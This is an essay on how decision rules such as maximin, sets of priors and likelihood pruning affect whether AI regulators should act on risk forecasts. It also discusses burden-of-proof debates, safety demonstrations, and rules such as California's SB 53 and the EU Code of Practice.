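Savage's ladder owner and Manski's planner consider only worst outcomes. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) explain in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* that this is equivalent to using maximin with a set that contains every possible prior. That set includes a prior that assigns probability 1 to the ladder being defective, and another that assigns probability 1 to the new treatment being slightly worse than the old one. These priors are dogmatic, so no test or trial result can change those probabilities.

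Evidence matters again when the set of priors is narrower. If the ladder owner's priors put the probability of a defect at no more than 50%, a test with forecast A's error rates is worth 0.45. In the medical case, suppose the planner's set has only two priors. Under one, all success rates for the new treatment are equally likely. Under the other, the expected success rate is 1%, with as much confidence as if it were based on 100 earlier patients. Before a trial with 200 patients, a maximin planner would plan to adopt the new treatment if at least 150 recovered. So the claim that no amount of evidence could matter depends on the set of priors as well as the maximin rule.

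People who maximise expected value with a single prior can be just as stubborn. Someone who held only the second of the planner's priors would ignore any trial with 98 patients or fewer, because even if every patient recovered, the expected success rate would not rise above 50%. Savage, making a different point, describes Peter, who is nearly certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure and allows one chance in ten billion that the figure is 45%. If it is 45%, a random sample of 1,001 ballots has only about an even chance of raising Peter's probability for the truth to 5%. Savage does not blame expected utility for this, and it would be inconsistent to blame maximin for stubbornness that comes from a similar prior.

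A problem peculiar to maximin is that greater uncertainty can make information less valuable. In the earlier example, perfect information is worth 8 to a regulator whose credal set runs from 0.01 to 0.2. If new disagreements among experts raise the upper bound to 0.99, the same information is worth 0.1. For someone with a single prior, by contrast, information is worth most when they are undecided between the options. This seems a more serious objection to maximin than the ladder, because it doesn't depend on dogmatic priors.

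The prior that governs a maximin decision also depends on what is at stake. Suppose systems of the same kind are already in use abroad, and the regulator can spend 1 on emergency preparations that would save 20 if those systems are dangerous. With priors from 0.01 to 0.5, preparing has its worst expected value, −0.8, at 0.01, so the regulator declines. It therefore restricts the system at home as if the probability of danger were 50%, but refuses to prepare as if it were 1%. No single prior supports both choices, since the first requires a probability above 9.1% and the second a probability below 5%. Forecast A has no value for the decision about permission but is worth about 0.07 for the decision about preparations. A defender could reply that a cautious regulator should test each proposed action against the assumptions least favourable to it, but doing so leads the regulator to assume different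 probabilities for the same danger.

Maximin also ignores how many people hold an opinion and how good their reasons are. Savage called a related rule for group decisions "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason. If one adviser with a prior of 99% joins a group whose most pessimistic member is at 50%, the likelihood ratio a test needs rises from 10 to 990. Expected value avoids this by giving the new adviser limited weight, although somebody has to choose the weight. A maximin regulator can only include the adviser's prior or leave it out. Savage imagined an investigator leaving out opinions that almost all educated people regard as superstitious. That line is much harder to draw among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, about one in twenty of whom answered 70% or more.

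## The view that developers should have to show safety, whatever the forecasts say

A supporter of precaution can accept that a maximin regulator will often disregard forecasts and still think the regulator is right. On this view, forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe are too weak to justify the risk, so developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

### Opposite conclusions from the same doubt

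Some opponents of regulation have the same doubt about forecasts. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider three ways of justifying a probability to a sceptic and argue that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters cannot generalise from similar events, because there have been none. They also lack a reliable theory of technological progress and politics to calculate from, whereas astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. The the third way is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the specialist forecasters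 gave 1% or less.

A good track record may not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it, while the other never gives a figure below 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the first is better, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. This matters most when a decision depends on very small probabilities. The threshold in the regulator's example is higher, since permission is the better option whenever the probability is below 9.1%. On ordinary events, track records can distinguish a forecaster who says 3% from one who says 12%, but skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI.

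The law professor Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments have long acted on dangers they could only estimate roughly, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson also thinks the experts' estimates have some basis. A forecaster can separately estimate the chances that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then causes extinction, and multiply them to get the overall risk. Each of these events has partial precedents, including AI systems that have pursued the wrong goal and species that humans have wiped out.

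The method makes a forecaster's reasoning easier to examine, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the range. If each of the three probabilities could be anything from 10% to 90%, their product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also writes that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more, but that fits the answers to only one wording of the 2023 survey question.

Tokson concludes that policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, which for AI means regulating now, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They argue that a liberal government must be able to justify limits on freedom to the people they affect, so those who want the limits must provide the evidence for them. They favour policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible.

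The disagreement is largely about what a government should do by default. Suppose a regulator departs from its default only if the alternative is better under every prior in the credal set, which again runs from 0.01 to 0.5. The choice of default then determines which prior matters:

| Default | Prior that decides | That prior after forecast A |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0.01 | 8.3% after an alarm, so the regulator still permits |
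| Restrict | 0.5 | 10% after a clear verdict, so the regulator still restricts |

In the example, maximin leads to the same choices as restricting by default. A regulator that permits by default is no more responsive to forecast A, so critics who object to maximin only because it ignores forecasts would have to object to the permissive rule as well.

Supporters of precaution need a separate reason for making restriction the default, and the usual one is that extinction is irreversible. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of AI*, argue that if people proceed slowly now, later generations can still decide to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a prediction about unprecedented events, so it needs the support they find lacking in other people's predictions. Their point about justification is harder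 to dismiss, because people who lose by a restriction, such as those who would have used a freely available model, can fairly ask what evidence would end it.

### When planning for the worst is reasonable

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions under which maximin is a reasonable form of precaution, adapting them from Rawls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists four:

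- Decision-makers cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or their knowledge of them is very insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, had already argued that climate change meets Rawls's criteria. Some possible outcomes were catastrophic and their probabilities unknown, while the estimated cost of stabilising emissions was about 2% of world production.

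AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since one possible outcome is extinction. It also nearly meets the condition about probabilities. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation under uncertainty, distinguishes cases where nobody can assign any probability from cases where people can at least set bounds. The wider the bounds, the smaller the difference between the two. A range from 1% to 50% rules out some probabilities, but it is too wide to settle whether the regulator should permit the system.

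Judging whether an AI catastrophe is realistic depends partly on forecasts. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a threat must meet a minimum standard of evidence before its severity counts. Otherwise, people could demand precautions against any disaster they could imagine. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G telephone networks damage health, which lacks a credible scientific basis. Among threats that meet the standard, more severe ones can justify action on weaker evidence. Expert estimates can help show that a threat meets the standard, and Tokson uses them this way. So a precautionary regulator who accepts forecasts as evidence that the danger is credible must, to be consistent, also consider forecasts that it is not.

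The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. *‘We simply do not know’* warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Arbel, Tokson and Lin reply that many of the more likely benefits also bring harms, as when growth comes with unemployment. They add that human existence is already extremely valuable and that people would keep innovating without super-capable AI. They are arguing that the possible loss is far greater than the possible gain, which is a weaker claim than saying that the gain hardly matters.

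In the regulator's example, where the priors run from 0.01 to 0.5, every prior favours restriction if the loss from a dangerous system is more than 99 times the benefit of a harmless one. If the loss is smaller than the benefit, every prior favours permission. Maximin makes a difference only between these limits, where the priors disagree. This gives some support to an objection that *‘We simply do not know’* considers, that the case for maximin is trivial when its conditions hold, because people who give up almost nothing by avoiding a catastrophe hardly need maximin to justify avoiding it.

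The examples writers have used to support maximin also give some reason to be wary of it. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for the rule, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. *‘We simply do not know’* describes both examples as badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* challenges Gardiner's claim that the conditions match people's intuitions about when to be cautious, and argues that no single formula can match them.

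Other arguments for precaution don't depend on maximin. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) add a catch-all possibility to a decision problem to represent events that nobody has described. The decision-maker gives it a weight and sets bounds on how much better or worse each option could turn out under it. Suppose permission is better by 4.5 after weighting the foreseen possibilities, as it was for the regulator with a single prior of 0.05. If the catch-all has a weight of 0.05 and permission would be at least 100 worse than restriction under it, that subtracts at least 5, and restriction becomes the better option. Forecasts of the foreseen dangers would not remove this reason for caution. But the regulator has to choose the weight and the bounds with little evidence to base them on.

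*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for concentrating on bad outcomes. One is dislike of unknown probabilities. The other, which the paper argues is the better foundation for precaution, is the view that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. Perfect forecasts would remove the reason for caution if a regulator were cautious only because the probabilities are unknown, but some caution would remain if worse outcomes deserve extra attention anyway.

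### What a safety demonstration adds

A safety demonstration is evidence that a system meets a safety standard, which the developer must produce before proceeding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that supporters generally mean proof to a set threshold, although critics often assume they mean proof with absolute certainty. For a maximin regulator, the threshold follows from the likelihood ratio needed to justify permission. In the example with a p-max of 0.5, a test like B has to clear fewer than 9% of dangerous systems. A developer could show this with 95% confidence by running the test on 32 systems already known to be dangerous, provided that it flagged every one. If the loss were a hundred times the benefit, the developer would need 332 such systems.

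Developers can reach these numbers if they can build dangerous systems to test, although the test might work less well on dangerous systems built by accident.

The developer also usually has the best access to the evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, in a case that New Zealand brought over nuclear tests. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when damage might be irreversible, because the party threatening the damage may hold most of the relevant information. AI developers likewise control the training data, the internal workings of the system and the conditions of any test. If regulators treat a system as safe until someone proves otherwise, developers may prefer not to investigate its risks.

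Placing the burden on developers also partly answers Savage's complaint that maximin discourages people from gathering evidence. The four independent forecasts that were worth only about 0.06 to a regulator with a p-max of 0.99 would be worth about 6.5 to a developer with a single prior of 0.01 and the same payoffs, because the regulator will restrict the developer's system without them. The regulator's rule therefore gives the developer a reason to pay for evidence that the regulator would not pay for itself.

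For the same reason, a developer might repeat a test until its system passes. Suppose a developer can run forecast A ten times, with independent errors, and report only one clear verdict. About 65% of dangerous systems and almost all harmless ones would get at least one clear verdict, so the likelihood ratio of the reported verdict would fall from 9 to about 1.5. A regulator therefore needs to see all the results.

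A safety demonstration can also distinguish one system from another, which a forecast about AI in general cannot do. Suppose forecasters established beyond doubt that one new system in five is dangerous. Permitting a system would have an expected value of −12, so the regulator would restrict them all and get 0. With test B, it could permit the systems that passed, for an expected value of 6.2 per system. A fairly good test of each system would be more useful here than even a perfect forecast of the overall proportion.

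In the United States, a company seeking approval for a new drug must similarly produce evidence from controlled trials that the drug is safe and effective. A general forecast about the pharmaceutical industry would not help it. The company starts with laboratory and animal studies, then tests the drug on small groups of people and later on larger ones. If 3,000 people take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the company can be 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than about one person in a thousand. AI developers cannot measure the frequency of catastrophes this way, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a system can do something dangerous and whether its safeguards hold.

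Arbel, Tokson and Lin would require approval before development as well as before release. They cite an accident at OpenAI in which a code change reversed the sign of a training objective, and a language model learned to produce the kind of text that people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The model was harmless, but a check just before release might come too late with a more capable system.

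### What rules and proposals require

Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which California enacted a year later, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. But the law sets no level of risk above which a developer must withhold a model, and it doesn't require an official to approve a release.

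Disclosure of this kind is closer than a ban to the policies Narayanan and Kapoor favour, because it does relatively little harm if the danger turns out to be negligible. It may also give a regulator some of the evidence needed to set a stricter standard later.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a safety demonstration. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models decide in advance which risks they will accept, with a margin for error. They commit to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and send their reasons to the European Commission's AI Office. The weakness is that developers write the standard themselves. In the regulator's example, a developer that considered no probability of danger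 above 5% would permit its own system without any test, whereas a regulator with a p-max of 0.5 would not.

Under the Code, developers also estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, and may use surveys and other people's forecasts to do so. These estimates help them prepare safeguards in time, but do not replace the assessment of a particular model.

The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, want a much stricter rule, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The ban doesn't depend on any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The signatories don't specify what evidence would be enough or how many scientists could disagree. If a broad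 consensus could include one dissenter in twenty, the researchers who put the risk at 70% or more in 2023 might not be able to keep the ban in place. Under maximin, a regulator that kept their prior in its credal set would still have to satisfy them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more gradual proposal on 30 November 2026. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text, so this measurement would determine when a company had to show its safeguards. The proposal's effect would depend on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

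### A standard that nobody can meet

Critics can object that a regulator that demands impossible evidence has in effect imposed a permanent ban. The objection is correct if p-max is 1, or if the regulator accepts only behavioural tests and thinks those tests would miss too much of the danger. A regulator in either position should say that it is imposing a ban and defend it as one. In other cases, the regulator can publish in advance the results that would be sufficient, as it could with test B when p-max is 0.5. Arbel, Tokson and Lin add that regulators could relax the rules in an emergency, for example if strong AI could help stop an exceptionally lethal pandemic.

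A regulator can also let development proceed in steps. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a firm developing a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The firm can stop at any level of development but cannot go back, and it is willing to take more risk than the regulator. Both learn as the technology advances, but the firm learns more, and the regulator does not know what the firm learns or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case result over everything the firm might learn and, in a stronger version, everything it might want.

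In the 2025 version of the paper, that rule is an adaptive sandbox. The firm may develop the technology without additional tax up to a limit, which the regulator raises or lowers as its own information changes. Below the limit, the firm can act on what it learns, and whenever it has seen enough to want to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. If the harm would come as a rare disaster, each period without one makes the firm slightly more confident, which can keep it going even when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Without a limit, a small amount of learning can therefore lead to a worse outcome than no learning. In the 2024 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo stress that their approach does not require holding up technological progress forever.

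A simplified version of their payoffs shows how the limit could move. Suppose developing a technology to level *l* gains *l* if it is beneficial and loses e^*l* − 1 if it is harmful. If the regulator expects to learn nothing more, its best limit is the natural logarithm of the odds that the technology is beneficial. When the probability of harm is 10%, those odds are 9 to 1 and the limit is about 2.2. A clear verdict from forecast A would raise the limit to about 4.4. An alarm would lower it to 0 but could not undo development that had already happened. A firm that bore only a tenth of the losses would always want to go about 2.3 further than the regulator.

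Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the firm start with the same single prior, so their result does not justify basing policy on p-max. But their sandbox can be combined with a credal set. With priors from 0.01 to 0.5 and the payoffs above, a maximin regulator would start with a limit of 0 and raise it to about 2.2 after a clear verdict from forecast A. The forecast would be worth about 0.59 to this regulator, for the same reason it had value when a limited release was possible.

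A sandbox is much less useful if the danger appears suddenly. If even the smallest step could cause a loss of 100, a low limit would reduce the benefits without reducing the potential loss. Altman and Brockman's proposal has a similar weakness, because a model's perplexity could improve gradually while its ability to cause a catastrophe increased sharply.

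## The view that the set of priors, or the way it is updated, is at fault

Koh and Sanguanmoo's sandbox lets evidence matter by giving the regulator more options. Other writers would keep the options and the maximin rule but change the credal set. Some would exclude the most extreme priors from the start, while others would drop them only if they predict the evidence badly.

### Sets that never learn

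Both proposals respond to belief inertia, the failure of a very wide credal set to narrow however much evidence arrives. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, illustrates it with an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly a tenth of them are. Someone with no idea which is true might have a credal set containing every probability from 0 to 1 that all the marbles are green. They then draw a green marble, which is ten times as probable if all the marbles are green as if a tenth are. Every prior strictly between 0 and 1 rises, but the set still runs from 0 to 1, and it would even after four billion green marbles in a row.

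Leaving out 0 and 1 makes no difference. Suppose a regulator's set contains every probability of danger above 0 and below 1. After a clear verdict from forecast A, the prior of 99% falls to about 92%, but the prior of 99.9% falls only to about 99.1%, and there is always a more pessimistic prior that remains higher still. Under maximin, this regulator would restrict the system after any number of clear verdicts, whereas four were enough to end the restriction when the set stopped at 99%.

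Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is hard to limit to a few claims. Many people adopt sets of priors because they do not want their opinions to go beyond their evidence. That suggests including every prior the evidence permits, which means nearly every prior before any evidence arrives. Vallinder concludes that anyone who did this consistently would assign the full range of probabilities to every claim that their evidence did not strictly prove or disprove.

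This is awkward for a regulator whose credal set is supposed to contain every prior compatible with what is known. If a prior is compatible whenever nothing contradicts it, the regulator can never exclude a prior of 99.9999%, and maximin amounts to a permanent ban. So the regulator can use maximin only with a stricter standard for admitting priors.

The philosopher James Joyce, whose defence of credal sets is Vallinder's main target, accepts inertia in extreme cases. In Joyce's view, someone who knows nothing about a coin has no idea how past tosses bear on future ones, and so has no basis for learning from them. That seems reasonable for total ignorance, but AI regulators usually have some idea which test results would count in a system's favour, even if they disagree about how much.

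### Limits on the initial set

Rinard thinks ordinary comparisons can exclude the most extreme priors. If an urn holds a million marbles and all but one are green, anyone should be more confident of drawing a green marble from it than from an urn whose contents are unknown. Every acceptable prior must therefore put the probability of drawing green from the unknown urn below 0.999999. Similarly, if a regulator is more confident that a particular ticket in a million-ticket lottery will lose than that a system is dangerous, p-max is below 0.999999.

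This is enough to end inertia for a single system, since eight independent clear verdicts from forecasts like A would lower the highest probability of danger to about 2%. It adds little to the value of forecasts in advance. The regulator would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 million, and even perfect information would be worth only 0.00001.

Closer comparisons would help more. If the regulator is more confident that a die will not land on six than that the system is dangerous, p-max is below 5/6 and a ratio of 50 is enough. But an adviser who puts the danger at 90% would reject that comparison, so the regulator would need a reason to overrule the adviser. Rinard also admits that any exact endpoint for the range looks arbitrary. The endpoint matters in the regulator's example, where forecast A has some value when p-max is 0.47 and none when it is 0.48.

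Excluding extreme probabilities is also not enough when the regulator has to learn from a series of cases. Vallinder proves this for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the set contains every prior that starts with a probability of heads between 10% and 90% and doesn't rule out any possible bias. However the tosses land, the set will still cover that whole interval afterwards, because some of the priors change very slowly in response to new tosses. One might start at 89% and give that figure as much weight as if it came from a million earlier tosses. After 1,000 new tosses with 500 heads, its probability of heads would still be about 89%. With enough such tosses it would approach 50%, but the set contains other priors that would change even more slowly.

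Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, therefore proposes a limit on stubbornness. The proposal uses priors with two parameters. One, γ, is the starting probability, and the other, λ, is the number of past cases that the starting probability counts for. Applied to a series of similar AI systems, of which *h* out of *n* have turned out to be dangerous, the probability that the next one is dangerous is

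(γλ + h)/(λ + n).

If λ has no upper limit, the set never narrows. If λ is at most λ-max, the probability that the next system is dangerous lies between h/(n + λ-max) and (h + λ-max)/(n + λ-max), and this range narrows as cases accumulate.

Under this proposal, the regulator can begin with every probability between 0 and 1 and still learn. Bradley sees the wide starting range as an advantage because a narrower one can depend on how the problem is described. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres, and so face areas of up to 4 square metres. The probability that a cube's sides are shorter than 1 metre is 50% if lengths below and above 1 metre are treated as equally probable, but 25% if face area is divided into four equal ranges that are treated as equally probable.

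If every earlier system has been harmless, the highest probability of danger falls below the permission threshold of 1/11 only after more than ten times λ-max systems, which is 21 systems if λ-max is 2 and 1,001 if it is 100. Bradley thinks the choice of λ-max depends on how much risk of error a person will accept in forming beliefs, and doubts that rationality requires one answer. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* (Peden, 2024) objects to this kind of freedom from the standpoint of people who want evidence alone to settle what they believe, because two people with the same evidence could choose different maximums. The objection is weaker against a regulator, who has to set many standards that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how confident a developer must be in a test's error rate.

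A more practical difficulty is that the formula treats successive systems as alike, so that their order doesn't matter, but developers build each new frontier system to be more capable than the last. A pessimist can accept the limit on stubbornness and agree that 21 earlier systems were harmless, but still deny that they resemble the next one. The regulator also has to find out whether the earlier systems were harmless, which may mean letting somebody use them.

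Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, treats the ability to learn as a requirement on the whole set of priors, not on each prior in it. Bradley replies that setting a maximum for λ is enough to ensure this, and that each prior can be checked against the maximum separately. Both points seem right. Evidence would eventually outweigh a prior worth a million past cases, so that prior is not fatally flawed in itself, and a set containing it could still learn, though very slowly. Inertia arises only when λ has no upper limit across the set. The need for some maximum is therefore a requirement on the whole set, even though each prior can be tested individually once a maximum is chosen.

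### Dropping priors that predict badly

Likelihood pruning changes the updating instead of the starting point. Before conditioning on a piece of evidence, the regulator compares the probabilities that the various priors had given it, and drops the priors for which that probability was relatively low. The most drastic version is maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1993. It keeps only the prior or priors that gave the evidence the highest probability. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a milder rule in 2007. It keeps a prior p after evidence E if

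p(E) ≥ α × max over q in C of q(E),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 1 this is maximum-likelihood updating, and as α approaches 0 it becomes ordinary prior-by-prior updating.

In the regulator's example, a clear verdict from forecast A had a probability of 0.9 − 0.8p under a prior p. That is 0.892 for the prior of 0.01 and 0.5 for the prior of 0.5, so the pessimistic prior did 56% as well as the optimistic one. The choice of α then determines what the regulator does:

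| Updating after a clear verdict from A | Priors kept | Probability of danger afterwards | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.1% to 10% | Restrict |
| Pruning, α = 0.57 | 0.01 to 0.49 | 0.1% to 9.6% | Restrict |
| Pruning, α = 0.6 | 0.01 to 0.46 | 0.1% to 8.5% | Permit |
| Pruning, α = 0.75 | 0.01 to 0.29 | 0.1% to 4.3% | Permit |
| Maximum likelihood, α = 1 | 0.01 only | 0.1% | Permit |

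The switch comes when α exceeds about 0.58. At that point the regulator has dropped every prior above 9/19, and a clear verdict justifies permission under the priors that remain.

Pruning also ends inertia. A regulator that started with every probability from 0 to 1, including the dogmatic ones, and used an α of 0.75 would end up with a highest probability of 4.2%, almost the same as in the table. This is attractive if the original range reflected only ignorance, but alarming if somebody had good reasons for the pessimistic end, because a single result from a forecast that misses a tenth of dangerous systems has made the starting range almost irrelevant.

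The case for pruning is strongest when there are several systems. Suppose one prior gives every new system a 50% chance of being dangerous, another gives every one a 1% chance, and both treat the systems as independent. If ten systems in a row prove harmless, that record had a probability of about one in a thousand under the first prior and 90% under the second. With prior-by-prior updating, the regulator would keep the first prior and still have to consider a 50% chance that the eleventh system is dangerous. With pruning, it would drop that prior at any α above about 0.001, which seems right given how badly the prior fits the record.

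Results for a single system give much weaker grounds for dropping a prior. Under the prior of 0.5, the system has a 50% chance of being harmless, so the probability of any number of clear verdicts is at least about half what it is under the prior of 0.01. If α is less than 0.5, the prior of 0.5 therefore stays in the set, though conditioning can still bring the probability of danger under it close to zero.

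### Choosing the threshold

It is difficult to find a justification for the value of α that suits every case. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that someone who uses an α of 0.75 and starts with a wide range of priors would reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair after one toss lands heads. For a die, an α of 0.5 is enough to reject fairness after one throw. A person could lower α as the number of possible outcomes grew, but α would then no longer express only how quickly that person wants to learn.

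Pruning can also discard the hypothesis that justifies precaution. Suppose the loss from a dangerous system is 1,000 instead of 100, so that the regulator should restrict if the probability of danger is above about 1%. Under one prior, each system independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being dangerous; under another, the chance is 1 in 1,000. With an α of 0.75, the regulator would drop the more pessimistic prior after six harmless systems, even though a run like that has a 74% chance under that prior. With an α of 0.05, it would take 60 harmless systems, which is much closer to an ordinary statistical test. But with an α that low, pruning changes nothing after a single clear verdict from forecast A.

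Some philosophers working on related methods would make the threshold α depend on the stakes, keeping more priors when a mistake would be worse. A possible catastrophe would then call for a low α. But a larger loss also raises the α needed for permission. In the example with forecast A, the α needed rises from about 0.58 to about 0.93 when the loss rises from 100 to 1,000. A regulator that lowered α because of the stakes would therefore usually restrict, and its rule after pruning would be very close to the original one.

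How the regulator applies the threshold to several results also matters. Vallinder criticises a simpler version that drops any prior under which the evidence had less than some fixed probability. Its outcome can depend on the order of the evidence, and it can eliminate every prior, since any particular long sequence of results is improbable. Comparing each prior with the one that made the evidence most probable prevents the set from becoming empty, because that prior always survives.

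The order of results can still matter if the regulator drops priors after each one. Suppose one forecast like A returns clear and another returns an alarm. Together they should leave the probability of danger unchanged, because they cancel out. But with an α of 0.75, a regulator that saw the clear verdict first would end with a range from 1% to 29%, while one that saw the alarm first would end with a range from 34% to 50%. Epstein and Schneider avoid this by testing each prior against the whole record. A clear verdict followed by an alarm has the same probability under every prior, so the regulator would drop none of them and keep the range from 1% to 50%.

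A regulator that tests priors against the whole record can still abandon its own plans. Before the forecast, the regulator plans to restrict whatever the verdict. After a clear verdict and pruning with an α of 0.75, permission is worth at least 5.3 under every remaining prior, so the regulator permits, even though a clear verdict was one of the two results it had planned for. Supporters of pruning can answer that people should judge a sequence of choices as a whole, even if each step looks attractive by itself. Peden and colleagues object that this requires people to remember their past decisions. A public agency with written records can do that easily, but it would also have to treat its earlier plan as binding, and then pruning would not change what it did.

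None of these versions rules out hidden danger. Suppose the credal set also contains a prior that gives a 50% chance to hidden danger and none to danger that tests can detect. Under this prior, a clear verdict has a probability of 0.9, because harmless and secretly dangerous systems pass equally often. Under the optimistic prior of 0.01, the probability is slightly lower, at 0.892. Maximum-likelihood updating would therefore keep the prior with hidden danger and drop the optimistic one. At a lower α, both would be kept, and the highest probability of danger would stay at 50% however many tests the system passed.

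### Three updating rules compared

Statisticians have several ways to update a set of probabilities, and these can give sharply different results. Gong and Meng compare three of them in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. The generalised Bayes rule updates the set prior by prior. Dempster's rule finds a new upper limit for a hypothesis by dividing the highest joint probability of the hypothesis and the evidence by the highest probability of the evidence. The Geometric rule finds a new lower limit by dividing the corresponding lowest probabilities.

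An old puzzle that Gong and Meng discuss shows the difference most clearly. Three prisoners, A, B and C, face execution, but one of them, chosen at random, will receive parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one with parole, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how often the guard would pick B. Before the conversation, A's chance of parole was exactly 1/3. Afterward, prior-by-prior updating gives a range from 0 to 1/2, Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, and the Geometric rule gives exactly 0.

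By symmetry, each rule would give the same answer if the guard had named C. Whichever name the guard gives, A's chance therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 under Dempster's rule and falls to 0 under the Geometric rule. Gong and Meng call this sure loss, because anyone who accepted bets at the odds before and after the guard speaks could be made to lose money for certain. Maximum-likelihood updating has the same defect. It keeps only the prior under which the guard always names B when free to choose, which makes A's chance 1/2. The threshold rule also has this defect when α is above 0.75, because A's chance is then above 1/3 under every remaining prior, whichever name the guard gives.

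Gong and Meng show that prior-by-prior updating can never lead to sure loss, but it is the most prone of the three rules to dilation, in which a probability interval widens whatever the outcome of an observation. They also find that without any prior information, neither it nor the Geometric rule can learn from data, however informative the data are. Dempster's rule can learn then, but it sometimes produces sure loss. Gong and Meng conclude that no automatic procedure can choose among the rules, because each one fills in missing information in a different way. In the puzzle, the missing information is how the guard chooses a name. For a regulator, it might be how a developer chooses which of two test results to publish, in which case the best remedy would be to ask for both.

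### What wide sets cost in a betting game

Supporters of credal sets often recommend them as a cautious guide to action. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024), in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, tested them by having computer players bet on a simulated coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four tosses and could then bet on the fifth or abstain. A random number δ between 0 and 1 set the odds. A bet on heads won 1 − δ or lost δ, and a bet on tails won δ or lost 1 − δ. The players remembered all earlier tosses, and each test ran for 1,000 games with the same coin, whose probability of heads was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

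One player, called Stan, had a single prior that treated all biases as equally likely, and maximised expected winnings. The others updated each prior in a set separately, and used nine different decision rules. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Stan earned significantly more on average. When the coin was strongly biased, Stan beat all the players with sets. Some of them matched Stan on the other coins, but none did better. Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, because players who abstained had fewer early winnings to cover their later losses.

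Peden and colleagues, for example, used a set of priors that ran from a 1% to a 99% initial probability of heads, with each extreme given the weight of 100 earlier tosses. Suppose the true probability of heads is 90%, a player has seen eight heads in nine tosses, and δ is 0.7. Stan's probability of heads is now 82%, so Stan bets on heads. The probabilities in the set still run from 8% to 98%, so a maximin player would abstain. At those odds, the player would go on abstaining for about 70 games, even though a bet on heads gains 0.2 on average.

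Faster updating did not solve the problem. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, tried an approach based on Dempster's rule, which always gives a range at least as narrow as prior-by-prior updating does. Players using it still did worse than Stan. Peden and colleagues then tested pruning with an α of 0.75, combined with a rule that gives three-quarters of the weight to the best case and a quarter to the worst. They found no statistically significant difference from prior-by-prior updating. A variant that moved quickly towards the more frequent result caught up with Stan on strongly biased coins, but did badly on coins closer to fair.

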